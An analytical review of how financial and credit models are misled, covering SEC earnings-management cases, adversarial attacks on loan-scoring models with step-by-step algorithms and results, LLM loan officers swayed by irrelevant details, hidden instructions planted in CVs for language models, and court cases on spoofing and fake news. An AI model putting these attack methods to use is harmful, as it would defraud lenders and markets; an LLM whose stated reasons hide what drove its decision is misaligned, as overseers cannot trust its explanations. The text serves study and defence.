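In 2021, Healthcare Services Group agreed to pay $6 million for failing to record likely losses on time, according to Compliance Week's *All EPS Initiative articles*. The case closest to the worked example is Rollins, a pest control company that paid $8 million. The SEC found that Rollins had cut its accounting reserves by enough to round EPS up to the next cent (*Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management*, 2022). Gentex paid $4 million after the SEC (2023) brought a case over a reduction in the money set aside for bonuses. Without the reduction, Gentex would have missed the estimates by one cent, according to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2023).

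Interface, Fulton, Rollins and Gentex neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The SEC's announcements about these companies don't mention missing fours, so it's unclear whether that pattern led investigators to any of them.

### The same accounting choice in two scores

Accruals also affect scores that lenders and investors calculate from a company's accounts. Edward Altman's Z-score, published in 1968, estimates how close a manufacturer is to bankruptcy:

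Z = 1.2 × (working capital / assets) + 1.4 × (retained earnings / assets) + 3.3 × (operating profit / assets) + 0.6 × (market value of shares / liabilities) + 1.0 × (sales / assets)

Working capital is short-term assets minus short-term debts, and retained earnings are past profits the company has kept. A score below 1.81 signals distress, and one above 2.99 signals safety.

Suppose a company expects some customers not to pay their bills, and lowers its estimate of those losses by $10 million. Customers have paid nothing extra, but short-term assets, operating profit and retained earnings all rise by $10 million. Leaving aside tax:

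| $ million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working capital | 100 | 110 |
| Retained earnings | 150 | 160 |
| Operating profit | 60 | 70 |
| Market value of shares | 450 | 450 |
| Liabilities | 600 | 600 |
| Sales | 800 | 800 |
| Total assets | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| **Z-score** | **1.78** | **1.82** |

An adjustment worth 1% of the company's assets has moved it out of the distress zone, though the same adjustment raises its operating profit by a sixth. A company that started with a score of 1.5 would still look distressed. If the customers fail to pay, the company will have to record the loss later, and its score will fall again.

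The same adjustment makes the company look worse on another score, Messod Beneish's 1999 M-score, which estimates whether a company has manipulated its earnings. Two of its eight inputs are the growth of unpaid customer bills relative to sales, with a weight of 0.92, and the part of profit that hasn't arrived as cash, divided by total assets, with a weight of 4.679. If unpaid bills were $100 million before the adjustment, the same share of sales as the previous year, the first input rises from 1.00 to 1.10 and the second by about 0.01, which adds about 0.14 to the score. Scores above a common cut-off of −1.78 suggest manipulation, so a company that moved from −1.85 to about −1.71 would attract suspicion.

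A lender that calculates both scores is therefore harder to mislead in this way than one that uses only Altman's. The company could look for an adjustment that improves one score without worsening the other, but it would have fewer to choose from.

### Altered text

Researchers have studied altered financial news more than altered filings. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* names modified earnings reports as a way to make trading algorithms place bad trades. A sentiment model that doesn't detect when rewording reverses a sentence's meaning may miss bad news that a company writes in the familiar phrasing of good news.

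*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) introduces a test of whether models can spot false financial information without seeing the original text. For the test, a language model made small changes to paragraphs of financial news while keeping them about the same length. It altered a number, reversed a direction, distorted a cause or exaggerated the tone. In one exaggerated version, a policy that might reduce a company's profit margins and lead to losses became one that could bankrupt the company.

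The exaggerated versions were checked with FinBERT to make sure that their sentiment had not reversed. A model that labels text only as positive, negative or neutral can therefore give the original and the exaggerated version the same label, although a lender would treat them very differently. A company could exploit the same weakness by understating bad news, for example by describing a threat to its survival as pressure on its margins. The benchmark doesn't test this, and its short news paragraphs are a poor stand-in for an annual report, in which the accounts and the auditor's opinion may contradict a misleading sentence.

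In tests by Rizvani and colleagues, hidden text reversed FinBERT's scores for many headlines. The same technique could in principle work in a filing, but the company would leave the evidence in a permanent public record under its own name.

### Wording, earnings management and falsification

A model may receive the same input from an honest company and a dishonest one. The company in the EPS example could report EPS of 21 cents in any of three ways. It could reduce its bonus reserve by $100,000 because staff have missed their targets and will receive smaller bonuses, in which case the reduction is correct and the accounting rules require it. Its finance chief could choose the same reduction, with no analysis to support it, because it brings EPS to 20.5 cents, which rounds up to 21. The company would then be in the same position as Gentex. Or it could invent a sale worth $100,000, which would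 falsify its accounts.

According to AlixPartners, Craig Lewis, then the SEC's chief economist, said in 2012 that "earnings management" includes both aggressive choices within the accounting rules and fraud that breaks them. Grundfest and Malenko acknowledge that a company may avoid fours through proper accounting. By contrast, Nicodemus (2022) reports an EPS Initiative case in which a maker of medical implants paid $2 million after executives allegedly manipulated its financial statements.

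A company can lawfully write "lower" instead of "declined", and make many similar substitutions, as long as the report as a whole doesn't mislead. But leaving out a restatement or an investigation to avoid a negative word could hide something investors need to know.

There is much less evidence that companies set out to mislead models than that they want to look good. The rounding data begin in 1980, long before funds downloaded filings in bulk, and the companies in the SEC's cases were aiming to meet analysts' estimates. The charges against Rollins included two antifraud provisions that cover negligence, so the SEC didn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

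The clearest statement of intent that Cao and colleagues cite is about speech. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up and that could affect the firm's share price. He described "a game of cat and mouse" between executives and the people who analyse their words. Ellis adapted to the software by avoiding certain words, which is not the same as making false statements.

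## How can small changes to a loan application alter a credit score?

Loan applicants, like companies preparing their accounts, supply much of the data that others use to judge them. The main difficulty in altering this data is that the fields on the form have to agree with one another and with records the lender already holds.

### Why methods made for images fail

If an attack method designed for images were used on a loan application, the altered form might list 2.3 children, a loan purpose halfway between "car" and "medical", and a date of birth that doesn't match the applicant's passport.

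Values on a loan application can each be plausible but contradict each other. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and pays $20,000 a year on debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 40%. Stating an income of $52,700 instead lowers the ratio to 38%, so an attack that changes the income but not the ratio breaks a feature constraint. When lenders calculate the ratio themselves, as many do, a false income also changes the ratio, and the two numbers still agree.

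Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, describe feature constraints with four kinds of rule: which fields an attacker can change, the highest and lowest value of each, whether it holds a category, a whole number or any number, and how fields relate. For example, an applicant's open credit accounts can't outnumber their total accounts. Software can turn this rule into a penalty:

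penalty = max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A record that lists 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2, while a consistent record has a penalty of 0. An attack can reduce the penalties while it searches for a change that fools the model.

### Changing the fields that people check least

LowProFool, the method that Ballet and colleagues developed, looks for the change r that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

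g(r) = L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

Here x is the original application and t is the decision the applicant wants. L is the model's loss, which shrinks as the model's output gets closer to that decision. The second term multiplies the change in each field by a weight v, which reflects how closely a person would check that field, then measures the total. The constant λ sets how much concealment matters compared with success. If income has a weight of 0.8 and the number of pets has a weight of 0.1, changing income by 0.1 counts as 0.08, while changing the number of pets by 0.5 counts as 0.05.

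The software starts with the unchanged record and lowers g in small steps, keeping every field within the range found in the data. It keeps the least noticeable of the versions that changed the model's decision. Ballet and colleagues tested it on neural networks, using 250 records from each of four credit data sets. It changed the decision for 94% of the German records, 97% of the Australian ones, 86% of the credit card customers and 94% of the loans from Lending Club, an American online lender.

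But no loan officer looked at the altered applications. The weights come from each field's correlation with the outcome, which may be a poor guide to what people check. A job title may predict repayment only weakly, but a lender can disprove it with one phone call. On the credit card data, the average weighted change was 6% of the distance to the most similar other customer. On the Australian data, it was nearly four times the distance to the most similar other applicant, so the altered applicant resembled the original much less than that other applicant did.

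LowProFool also treats whole numbers as continuous, drops categories that have no natural order, and ignores relations between fields. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, adapted it to handle other kinds of field and counted only altered records that obeyed the constraints. On Lending Club data, the adapted attack had no effect on four of five neural networks and lowered the accuracy of the fifth by 0.3 percentage points.

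### A test on a bank's own system

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tested a model that the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg had built to decide overdraft requests. The model is a random forest, in which 500 decision trees vote. An employee reviews each request the model rejects and can overrule the model. The customer gets the money for an approved request without further review, so an attacker only has to fool the model.

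The model takes 46 fields as input, and an attacker could change 16 of them. Three existing attack methods reversed the model's decision in 17 to 80% of cases, but none of the altered records met the bank's constraints.

Ghamizi and colleagues then wrote a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by selection and random variation. It gives each altered request a score, and lower is better:

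score = 2 × probability of rejection + size of change + 100 × (1 / amount requested) + 1,000 × constraint violations

The algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes a request that the model rejected and makes 40 versions of it by randomly changing the 16 fields.
2. It compares the versions in pairs and keeps the one with the better score.
3. It combines fields from the surviving versions to make new ones, and changes some of their values at random.
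4. It repeats this for 10,000 generations and returns the versions that obey the constraints.

In a trial on 4,000 rejected requests, the algorithm found versions that obeyed the constraints for 59% and versions that changed the decision for 27%. It found a single version that did both for 17% of requests, and one that did both with an overdraft of more than 1,000 currency units for 8.45%. Each request took about nine minutes on the bank's server.

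These changes were larger than those made by two of the methods that ignored the constraints, averaging about 0.9 in size compared with 0.10 and 0.37. The algorithm also tended to raise the amount to the maximum the system allows, which might attract attention later. It needed the model's estimated probability for hundreds of thousands of versions of each request, whereas a customer learns only whether the bank approved the overdraft. The trial is therefore a good test of what an insider or someone with a close copy of the model could do, but an ordinary customer could hardly repeat it. Retraining the model on the altered requests made the same attack fail.

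### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy combined a fast method that follows the model's slope with a slower search. The search comes from earlier work by Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) and resembles the one used on the bank's system. The fast method tries to increase

L′ = prediction error − sum of the penalties for broken constraints

and the whole attack runs in these steps:

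1. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, and changes the fields in the direction that most increases L′.
2. If the total change exceeds a limit ε, it scales the change back.
3. It repairs the record by recalculating any field that other fields determine, such as a debt-to-income ratio.
4. It repeats this ten times, halving the size of its steps when progress stalls.
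5. If the record still doesn't fool the model, the slower search takes over for 100 generations. It tries to fool the model, keep the change small and obey the constraints, all at once.

The credit data cover 1.2 million Lending Club loans, of which borrowers repaid about 80% and the lender wrote off the rest. Each record has 28 features. The researchers treated 19 of them as fixed because Lending Club controls them, and wrote ten rules about how features relate. The attack alters the records of written-off loans to try to make the model predict repayment. Robust accuracy is the share of these loans that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. An altered record that breaks a constraint counts as a failed attack.

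Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, later ran the same attack on a wider set of models:

| Model | Type | Bad loans recognised before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | Neural network | 68.1% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | Neural network | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| VIME | Neural network | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| TabTransformer | Neural network | 70.2% | 5.6% |
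| STG | Neural network | 66.0% | 52.6% |
| XGBoost | Boosted decision trees | 67.9% | 10.3% |
| Random forest | Decision trees | 64.6% | 27.5% |
| TabPFN | Pretrained | 59.7% | 9.0% |
| TabICL | Pretrained | 59.6% | 10.2% |

The attack made four of the five neural networks nearly useless at recognising bad loans. The fifth, STG, learns to ignore some of the fields, and it may have withstood the attack because it relies on ones that an applicant can't change. But when Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy allowed changes twice as large, its robust accuracy fell to 38.5%.

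The limit ε was 0.5 in the main tests. If each field runs from 0 to 1, the attack could change one field by half its range, or four fields by a quarter of their ranges. A loan officer might well notice changes that large. With the limit halved to 0.25, the attack still reduced RLN to 0% and TabNet to 0.7%, but it reduced VIME only to 17% and TabTransformer to 24%.

The data also contain only loans that Lending Club had approved, so they leave out rejected applicants, who would have the most reason to cheat. And since the models missed about a third of the bad loans even without manipulation, many risky borrowers could have got a loan with honest applications.

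### Neural networks and decision trees

The results for decision trees matter more to lenders. Boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, dominate credit benchmarks, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026). Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops also used tree-based models.

Trees have no slope to follow, so only the search half of the attack works on them directly. That may explain why XGBoost and the random forest did better than most of the neural networks. But an attacker can also prepare the changes on a neural network and then use them on the trees. When Djilani and colleagues did this with VIME, XGBoost recognised only 10.2% of the bad loans, about the same as under direct attack. The random forest recognised 6.5%, compared with the 27.5% in the table. The direct search had evidently missed many changes that would have worked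 on the random forest, so the forest's apparent resistance came mostly from the weakness of the search.

Changes designed to fool one type of tree model worked less well on the other. XGBoost still recognised 42% of bad loans after an attack designed for the random forest, and the random forest recognised 39% after one designed for XGBoost.

All these models were trained on the same public data, which makes changes prepared on one model more likely to work on another. A real attacker would rarely have a bank's loan records. Pretrained models such as TabPFN may make this less of an obstacle, because they can classify new records from a few thousand examples without further training. Changes prepared on TabPFN reduced XGBoost's robust accuracy to 32.7%.

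### Changing only what an applicant controls

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) also used Lending Club data on about 396,000 loans but found much less damage. It allowed changes to only six fields: income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balance, the share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and postcode.

ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gradient-based attacks lowered it from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88 for logistic regression and a neural network. For a transformer, a more complex kind of neural network, it fell to 0.856 in the worst case. One gradient-based attack reduced the number of defaults that logistic regression predicted by 7%, from about 17,200 to 15,900.

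The two sets of results are hard to compare. ROC AUC depends only on how applicants are ranked, so an attack that raised every applicant's score equally would leave it unchanged, even if hundreds of bad loans crossed the cut-off. The models were also unusually accurate for this lender's data, flagging about 76% of bad loans while approving 84% of good ones. If much of that accuracy came from fields the attack did not change, a more typical model would be more vulnerable.

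The list of six fields also overstates what an applicant can easily change. Lenders usually get card balances and limits from a credit bureau, so an applicant would have to change the real balance or corrupt the bureau's record. The attack also changed income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, which can produce the contradiction in the $50,000 example.

"Small" is again a loose term. The attacks with a fixed limit could change each numerical field by up to a tenth of its range. If the highest income in the cleaned data were $250,000, that limit would be about $25,000, a large overstatement when the median borrower earned $64,000. A lender would discover the lie by checking one payslip.

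### What "imperceptible" should mean

People can see whether a change to an image is noticeable, but even an expert can't tell whether an income stated on a loan application is true just by looking at it. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that an altered record should be judged by whether it is coherent and whether the model reaches its decision in the usual way, not by the size of the change. Changing an applicant's age by one year can contradict the rest of the record, while much larger changes to several fields can be consistent with each other.

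Some fields depend on others through a formula the attacker doesn't know. For each of these, Itzhakev and colleagues train a model on genuine records to predict the field from the other fields. After changing income, for example, an attacker could use such a model to choose a credit limit that fits the new income.

One way to measure coherence is to train a separate anomaly detector for each outcome. Suppose an applicant who earns $41,000 claims $45,000 and gets a $30,000 loan. An income of $45,000 is ordinary among all applicants but may be rare among those approved for a $30,000 loan. A detector trained only on approved applications is therefore more likely to flag the altered application than one trained on all applications.

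The other check uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each field contributed to a decision. For example, if an approval depends heavily on the stated loan purpose, and no genuine approval has depended on it that heavily, the record is suspicious even if every value looks normal.

Both checks can flag honest people. One of the detectors flags a record when its anomaly score is more than two standard deviations above average. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would flag about 2.3% of genuine applications. The tests used data on Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video streams, so they don't show how well the method works on loans.

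Coherence is a better standard than size, but a coherent application can still be false. An applicant could invent a salary typical of their occupation, with matching debts and savings, and only evidence from outside the form could expose it. To be imperceptible, an attack would have to pass whatever checks the lender makes, and those differ between lenders. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy point out that nobody had compared the various definitions of imperceptibility with human judgement.

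### Language models that assess borrowers

Large language models can read material that a scoring formula can't, such as a letter explaining a missed payment. *LendNova* (2026) describes a large language model that estimates credit risk from the raw text of credit bureau records. Applicants don't write those records, but they do write letters and business plans and supply bank statements.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. They were looking for unintended influences on the decisions, not deliberate manipulation. Their software proposed details that might affect the decisions, wrote two versions of each application that differed in one such detail, and compared the results.

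In one example, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, although the finances were identical. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its explanations gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed, so a bank employee reading them would usually miss the cause.

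An effect of 3.7 points is small, but it is the average for one fixed detail. An attacker with a copy of the model could try many sentences to find the one that works best for a particular application. Across the study's hiring, loan and university admission tasks, the models also responded to the formality of the writing, which any applicant can change. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may react differently.

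Two other papers also test fairness and consistency, but neither includes an applicant who tries to find the model's weak points. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) uses real American mortgage applications in pairs that differ only in the income level and minority share of the neighbourhood. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) keeps the borrower the same, with a debt-to-income ratio of 40%, and varies the wording of the lender's request. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review of 60 studies, calls for more research on fairness, reproducibility and invented facts, but its conclusions don't mention manipulation by borrowers.

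*PhantomLint* (2025) found numerous CVs containing hidden instructions to language models, almost all of them telling the model to recommend the candidate. It also found hidden instructions in academic papers, theses and web pages. A borrower could hide similar text in a business plan, and it might work if the lender's model reads the document without a filter. This is an inference from other fields, because the paper's examples don't include loan documents.

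### When applicants respond to the rule

Most applicants don't have a copy of the model, but many know roughly what lenders reward. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* notes that rejected applicants in most jurisdictions have a right to know why they were turned down, and that they can use the answer in their next application. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016) studied this situation in *Strategic Classification*.

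They treat lending as a game with two moves. The lender announces a rule f, which gives 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An applicant with features x then changes them to whatever y gives the largest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c is the cost of the change as a fraction of what the loan is worth to the applicant. The applicant will make a change that wins approval if it costs less than the loan is worth. The lender expects this, and chooses the rule that gives the most correct decisions after everyone has responded.

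Suppose that people with a credit score of 600 or more are good borrowers, that a loan is worth $500 to each applicant, and that raising the score costs $10 a point without making repayment any more likely. Applicants will pay for up to 50 points. If the lender sets the cut-off at 600, everyone who starts at 550 or above gets a loan. If it sets the cut-off at 650, only the good borrowers, who start at 600 or above, get one.

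With the higher cut-off, a good borrower who starts at 610 has to spend $400 to raise a score that was already good enough, and one who doesn't know how to raise it gets no loan. The calculation also assumes that raising a score costs everyone the same. If some applicants can do it for $5 a point, those who start at 550 will also reach 650.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when the costs have a simple structure, as in this example. For arbitrary costs, even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. The lender also needs to know these costs, which researchers later tried to measure in a field experiment in Kenya.

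In their model, every response is gaming, because changing the features never changes whether the person will repay. Real responses are more varied. Suppose someone owes $4,000 on a credit card with a $5,000 limit, or 80% of it. They could pay off $2,000 or get the card company to double the limit. Either way, they use 40% of their limit, and a model that uses only this percentage gives both the same score. But paying off $2,000 reduces their debt, while a higher limit makes it easier to borrow more.

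A lender that also looks at the dollar balance can tell these two responses apart. But past loan records generally show only that people who use little of their limit tend to repay, not whether lowering the percentage makes anyone more likely to repay. Careful people may simply do both. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that designing a rule to encourage real improvement means solving this kind of causal problem. A lender could learn more by following borrowers who changed their habits for a known reason, such as a discount for paying down their cards that the lender offered to a randomly chosen group.

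## What cases of misled trading systems are on record?

Traders can learn how another firm's software responds and profit from it, much as loan applicants can learn what a lender rewards. Two Norwegians did this in 2007 and 2008, and court records show how the software went wrong. Other incidents are harder to interpret. For each case, it helps to ask whether the data were false or misleading, whether the change was small, whether software rather than people reacted, and whether anyone documented a loss.

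### Two day traders and a broker's robot

Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby were online day traders who didn't know each other. Both noticed that the offer prices of a few rarely traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange rose automatically after every purchase, however small.

The prices came from a program run by Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers, which acted as a market maker, offering both a buying and a selling price all day. The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes how the traders used it. They first bought a fairly large block of shares at the program's selling price. They then made several small purchases, each of which led the program to raise both its prices. Once its buying price was high enough, they sold everything back to it.

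Suppose the program buys at 99.80 kroner and sells at 100.20, and moves both prices by 0.20 after each trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100.20, then 50 shares each at 100.40, 100.60, 100.80 and 101.00. The 1,200 shares cost 120,340 kroner, and the program now buys at 100.80. The trader sells 600 shares at that price and the other 600 at 100.60, after the program lowers its price. The sales bring in 120,840 kroner, a gain of 500. Without the four small purchases, the trader would have had to sell the first 1,000 shares at 100.00, losing 200 kroner.

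The trick works because buying 50 shares moves the price as much as selling 600. The learning agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues tested in simulation exploited a milder form of the same flaw.

The traders had to finish within a few minutes, before another trade disturbed the pattern, and they sometimes lost money. Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 episodes and Larsen with 30, and put their gross gains at 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, an average of about 5,500 kroner per episode. Timber Hill was on the other side of all but a few of the trades, so it bore most of the loss. The judgment doesn't name the two men, but Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* does.

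A district court gave both men suspended prison sentences in 2010, an appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2012 by three votes to two. All five Supreme Court judges found that the trades had sent misleading signals and produced an artificial price, according to the prosecutor's slides (Knudsen (2012), in *Robotsaken*). The majority still acquitted, with some doubt, partly because the men had traded openly and on a small scale, and because experts said the market accepted such tactics. The majority also thought that a firm might reasonably choose an imperfect program and accept occasional losses to clever opponents.

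One of the dissenting judges argued that a human trader who kept losing money this way would soon have stopped, whereas the program carried on for months until the people responsible for it noticed. The judge also doubted that Timber Hill was the only one affected, because a manager at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times about price swings that affected the bank's own products.

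### Decoy orders in the futures market

Larsen and Veiby bought the shares that moved the price, whereas Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, used orders he meant to cancel. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price set now. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

For about ten weeks from August 2011, Coscia ran two programs he had commissioned. When he wanted to sell, a program placed a small sell order slightly above the market price, then much larger buy orders at rising prices. Other traders saw what looked like strong demand and bought from him. The program then cancelled the large orders and did the same in reverse so that he could buy at a lower price. In one copper futures example, he sold five contracts and bought them back one price step lower, all in two-thirds of a second.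 He repeated the cycle tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million, or at most about $140 a cycle.

Coscia's programs cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, or as soon as another trader began to fill one. On one exchange, other traders filled about 52% of his small orders but only 0.5% of his 24,814 large ones. He argued that every order was real and that anyone could have traded with it. The jury didn't accept this, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The CFTC (2013), the agency that regulates American futures markets, had already ordered Coscia and his company to pay $2.8 million and banned them from trading for a year.

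The large orders were often for 50 contracts or more, compared with as few as five on the other side, and at times put up to $50 million at risk. They were larger than the small changes to the order book that Goldblum and colleagues simulated.

There is good evidence that Coscia wanted to fool software. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", which the programmer took to mean that it should get other algorithms to react. Three algorithmic trading firms described their losses in court: Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour, and XTX Markets "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars". The ruling doesn't explain how their programs read the order book, so it's unclear whether Coscia's orders misled a forecasting model or set off a simpler rule.

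In 2025 the same appeals court upheld the convictions of three former precious-metals traders in spoofing cases, according to Casemine's *Seventh Circuit Re-Affirms "Spoofing = Fraud"* (2025).

### Did a spoofer cause the flash crash?

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered almost completely over the next fifteen. Five years later, American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a house near Heathrow Airport, of contributing to the crash. According to the industry body FIA (2015), they alleged that he used modified commercial software to place very large orders in E-mini futures, which follow the S&P 500 share index, and so created a "false impression" of supply and demand. Peterson (2015) reports in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* that Sarao allegedly made $40 million, but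 the alleged spoofing went on for five years, so that figure isn't his profit from the crash.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined that day's trading in detail in *The Flash Crash* and concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it. In their simulation, the market became unstable when few orders were waiting, and algorithmic traders then together drove prices down rapidly and steadily, as in the real crash (FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*).

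The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The authorities said that Sarao contributed to the crash, while the study mainly disputes that his orders were enough to cause it. A simulation can show that thin trading and fast algorithms could produce such a fall, but it can't rule out that his orders helped make the market thin. Sarao's later guilty plea to spoofing doesn't settle the question either, because spoofing is a crime whether or not a crash follows.

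### A false tweet from a trusted account

On 23 April 2013, shortly after 1 p.m. New York time, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell by more than 140 points almost at once and recovered within minutes, after the agency said the report was false.

The message added only 12 words to the day's news, but it was alarming and came from a trusted source. Users retweeted it 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to R&D World.

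It's uncertain how much of the selling came from software. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that programs that scan the news treated the tweet as real news. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* says the role of such software is unclear and notes that people sold too, although the odd capital letter in "Explosions" might have warned them. A fall within seconds suggests that software was involved, but programs that sell whenever prices drop could have deepened it without reading any news.

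The reported losses should also be read with care, because they are a brief change in price multiplied by all the shares in existence, and almost none of those shares changed hands at the low. O'Rourke (2013), in *Too Fast for the Market*, puts the fall in the value of American shares at $136 billion, WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* puts it at $121 billion for the S&P 500, and *Scientific American* mentions $200 billion. Someone who sold $1 million of shares after a 1% fall and bought them back after the recovery would have lost about $10,000, and the buyer would have gained that amount. None of these reports identifies anyone who made such a loss.

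### A forged takeover offer

Shortly before noon on 14 May 2015, forgers used the name of a fictitious firm, PTG Capital, to file an offer on the SEC's EDGAR database to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share, 181% above the previous day's closing price. They didn't have to break into anyone's account to do this. According to Fortune's *SEC enables Avon stock scam and doesn't seem to care* (2015), they announced the offer only on EDGAR, and Avon's shares rose by nearly 15% before the New York Stock Exchange halted trading. Other reports put the rise at 20%.

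Most traders either doubted the offer or didn't see it in time. The price rose 20%, which is about a ninth of the premium. If everyone had believed the offer, the price should have risen most of the way to $18.75, since a share that someone will soon buy for that amount is worth nearly as much today.

Software downloads so many of the filings on EDGAR that programs may well have been among the first to read this one. But these accounts don't establish who or what bought the shares.

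Within three weeks, the SEC sued Nedko Nedev, a Bulgarian trader, and several companies, and had about $2 million in two brokerage accounts frozen. It also accused them of similar schemes involving two other companies' shares. Nedev allegedly made about $5,000 by selling almost half of a position in Avon during the rise (The Frankowski Firm, *Accounts Frozen by SEC to Stop Fraudulent Avon Stock Manipulation*), and the alleged gains from all three stocks totaled tens of thousands of dollars (Stempel, *SEC sues over alleged hoax Avon buyout bid*). The case ended in March 2020 with settlements by two trading companies and a default judgment against Nedev, which a court can enter when a defendant doesn't contest the claims (SEC (2020)).

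### A misread interview

The largest market swing of this kind probably began as a mistake. On the morning of 7 April 2025, share prices were falling over President Trump's new tariffs when Kevin Hassett, his economic adviser, gave a television interview. About two hours later, an X account with 800 followers posted that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China, the earliest such post Euronews (2025) could find. AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) describes the claim as an apparent misinterpretation of Hassett's remarks, though its origin was unclear.

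Traders were already cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange at about 10:12, a minute before an account with more than 850,000 followers posted the false claim about pausing tariffs, according to GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025). Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* describes how the claim then spread. A presenter on the business channel CNBC read it aloud at about 10:15 and said the channel would try to find the source. By 10:18, an employee who wrongly thought colleagues had confirmed the claim had put it on the screen as a headline. Reuters, citing CNBC, sent it out at 10:20. The White House then denied it.

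Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) reported that share prices swung by 8% in about half an hour. People made each of the documented mistakes. But prices were rising before the large social media account posted the report and several minutes before the headline appeared on television, so some buyers had acted on an earlier source. Those buyers may have been people who saw the first posts, or programs that scan social media.

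Waiting for both CNBC and Reuters to carry the news would have protected a trading program only until 10:20. Reuters got the story from CNBC, which got it from social media, so the second report was not independent confirmation. The program would have needed to trace where each report came from or wait for a statement from the White House.

The $2.4 trillion figure, like those for the 2013 tweet, measures a temporary change in the value of all shares. Anyone who bought near the top and sold after the denial lost money, but those who kept their shares did well, because Trump announced a similar pause two days later.

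### Changed records in an analyst database

The incidents so far involved data that trading systems use when they make a decision. Firms also use stored records to test their strategies and train forecasting models. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston compared seven copies of I/B/E/S, a widely used database containing analysts' recommendations to buy, hold or sell American shares, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Past recommendations should have been the same in every copy, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of them had changed from one copy to the next.

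| Kind of change | Number of records, all copies |
|---|---|
| Recommendation deleted | 131,413 |
| Recommendation added | 74,214 |
| Analyst's name removed | 23,838 |
| Recommendation altered, for example from buy to hold | 15,828 |

The vendor, Thomson Financial, blamed most of the deletions on its data entry. It used a table to translate each brokerage firm's wording into a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). If a broker changed "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk might overwrite the old entry in the table instead of adding a new one. The system could then no longer translate the old wording, so every past recommendation that used it disappeared. In September 2001, one broker lost all 1,716 of its "market perform" recommendations this way, and they didn't return until November 2002. Most of the altered recommendations came from brokers who had adopted a new scale and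 asked Thomson to apply it to their past ratings.

Ljungqvist and colleagues then tested the same trading signals on different copies. An upgrade, such as a change from hold to buy, is a common signal to buy. Between 2.7% and 23.6% of the signals in the earlier copies were wrong, missing or spurious compared with a corrected version of the 2007 copy. Shares rose by an average of 2.30% in the three days around an upgrade in the 2004 copy, but by 3.02% in the corrected data. After downgrades were analysed the same way, the average fall was 3.79% in the 2004 copy and 4.72% in the corrected data. A firm that tested its strategy on the 2004 copy would have underestimated the strength of these signals.

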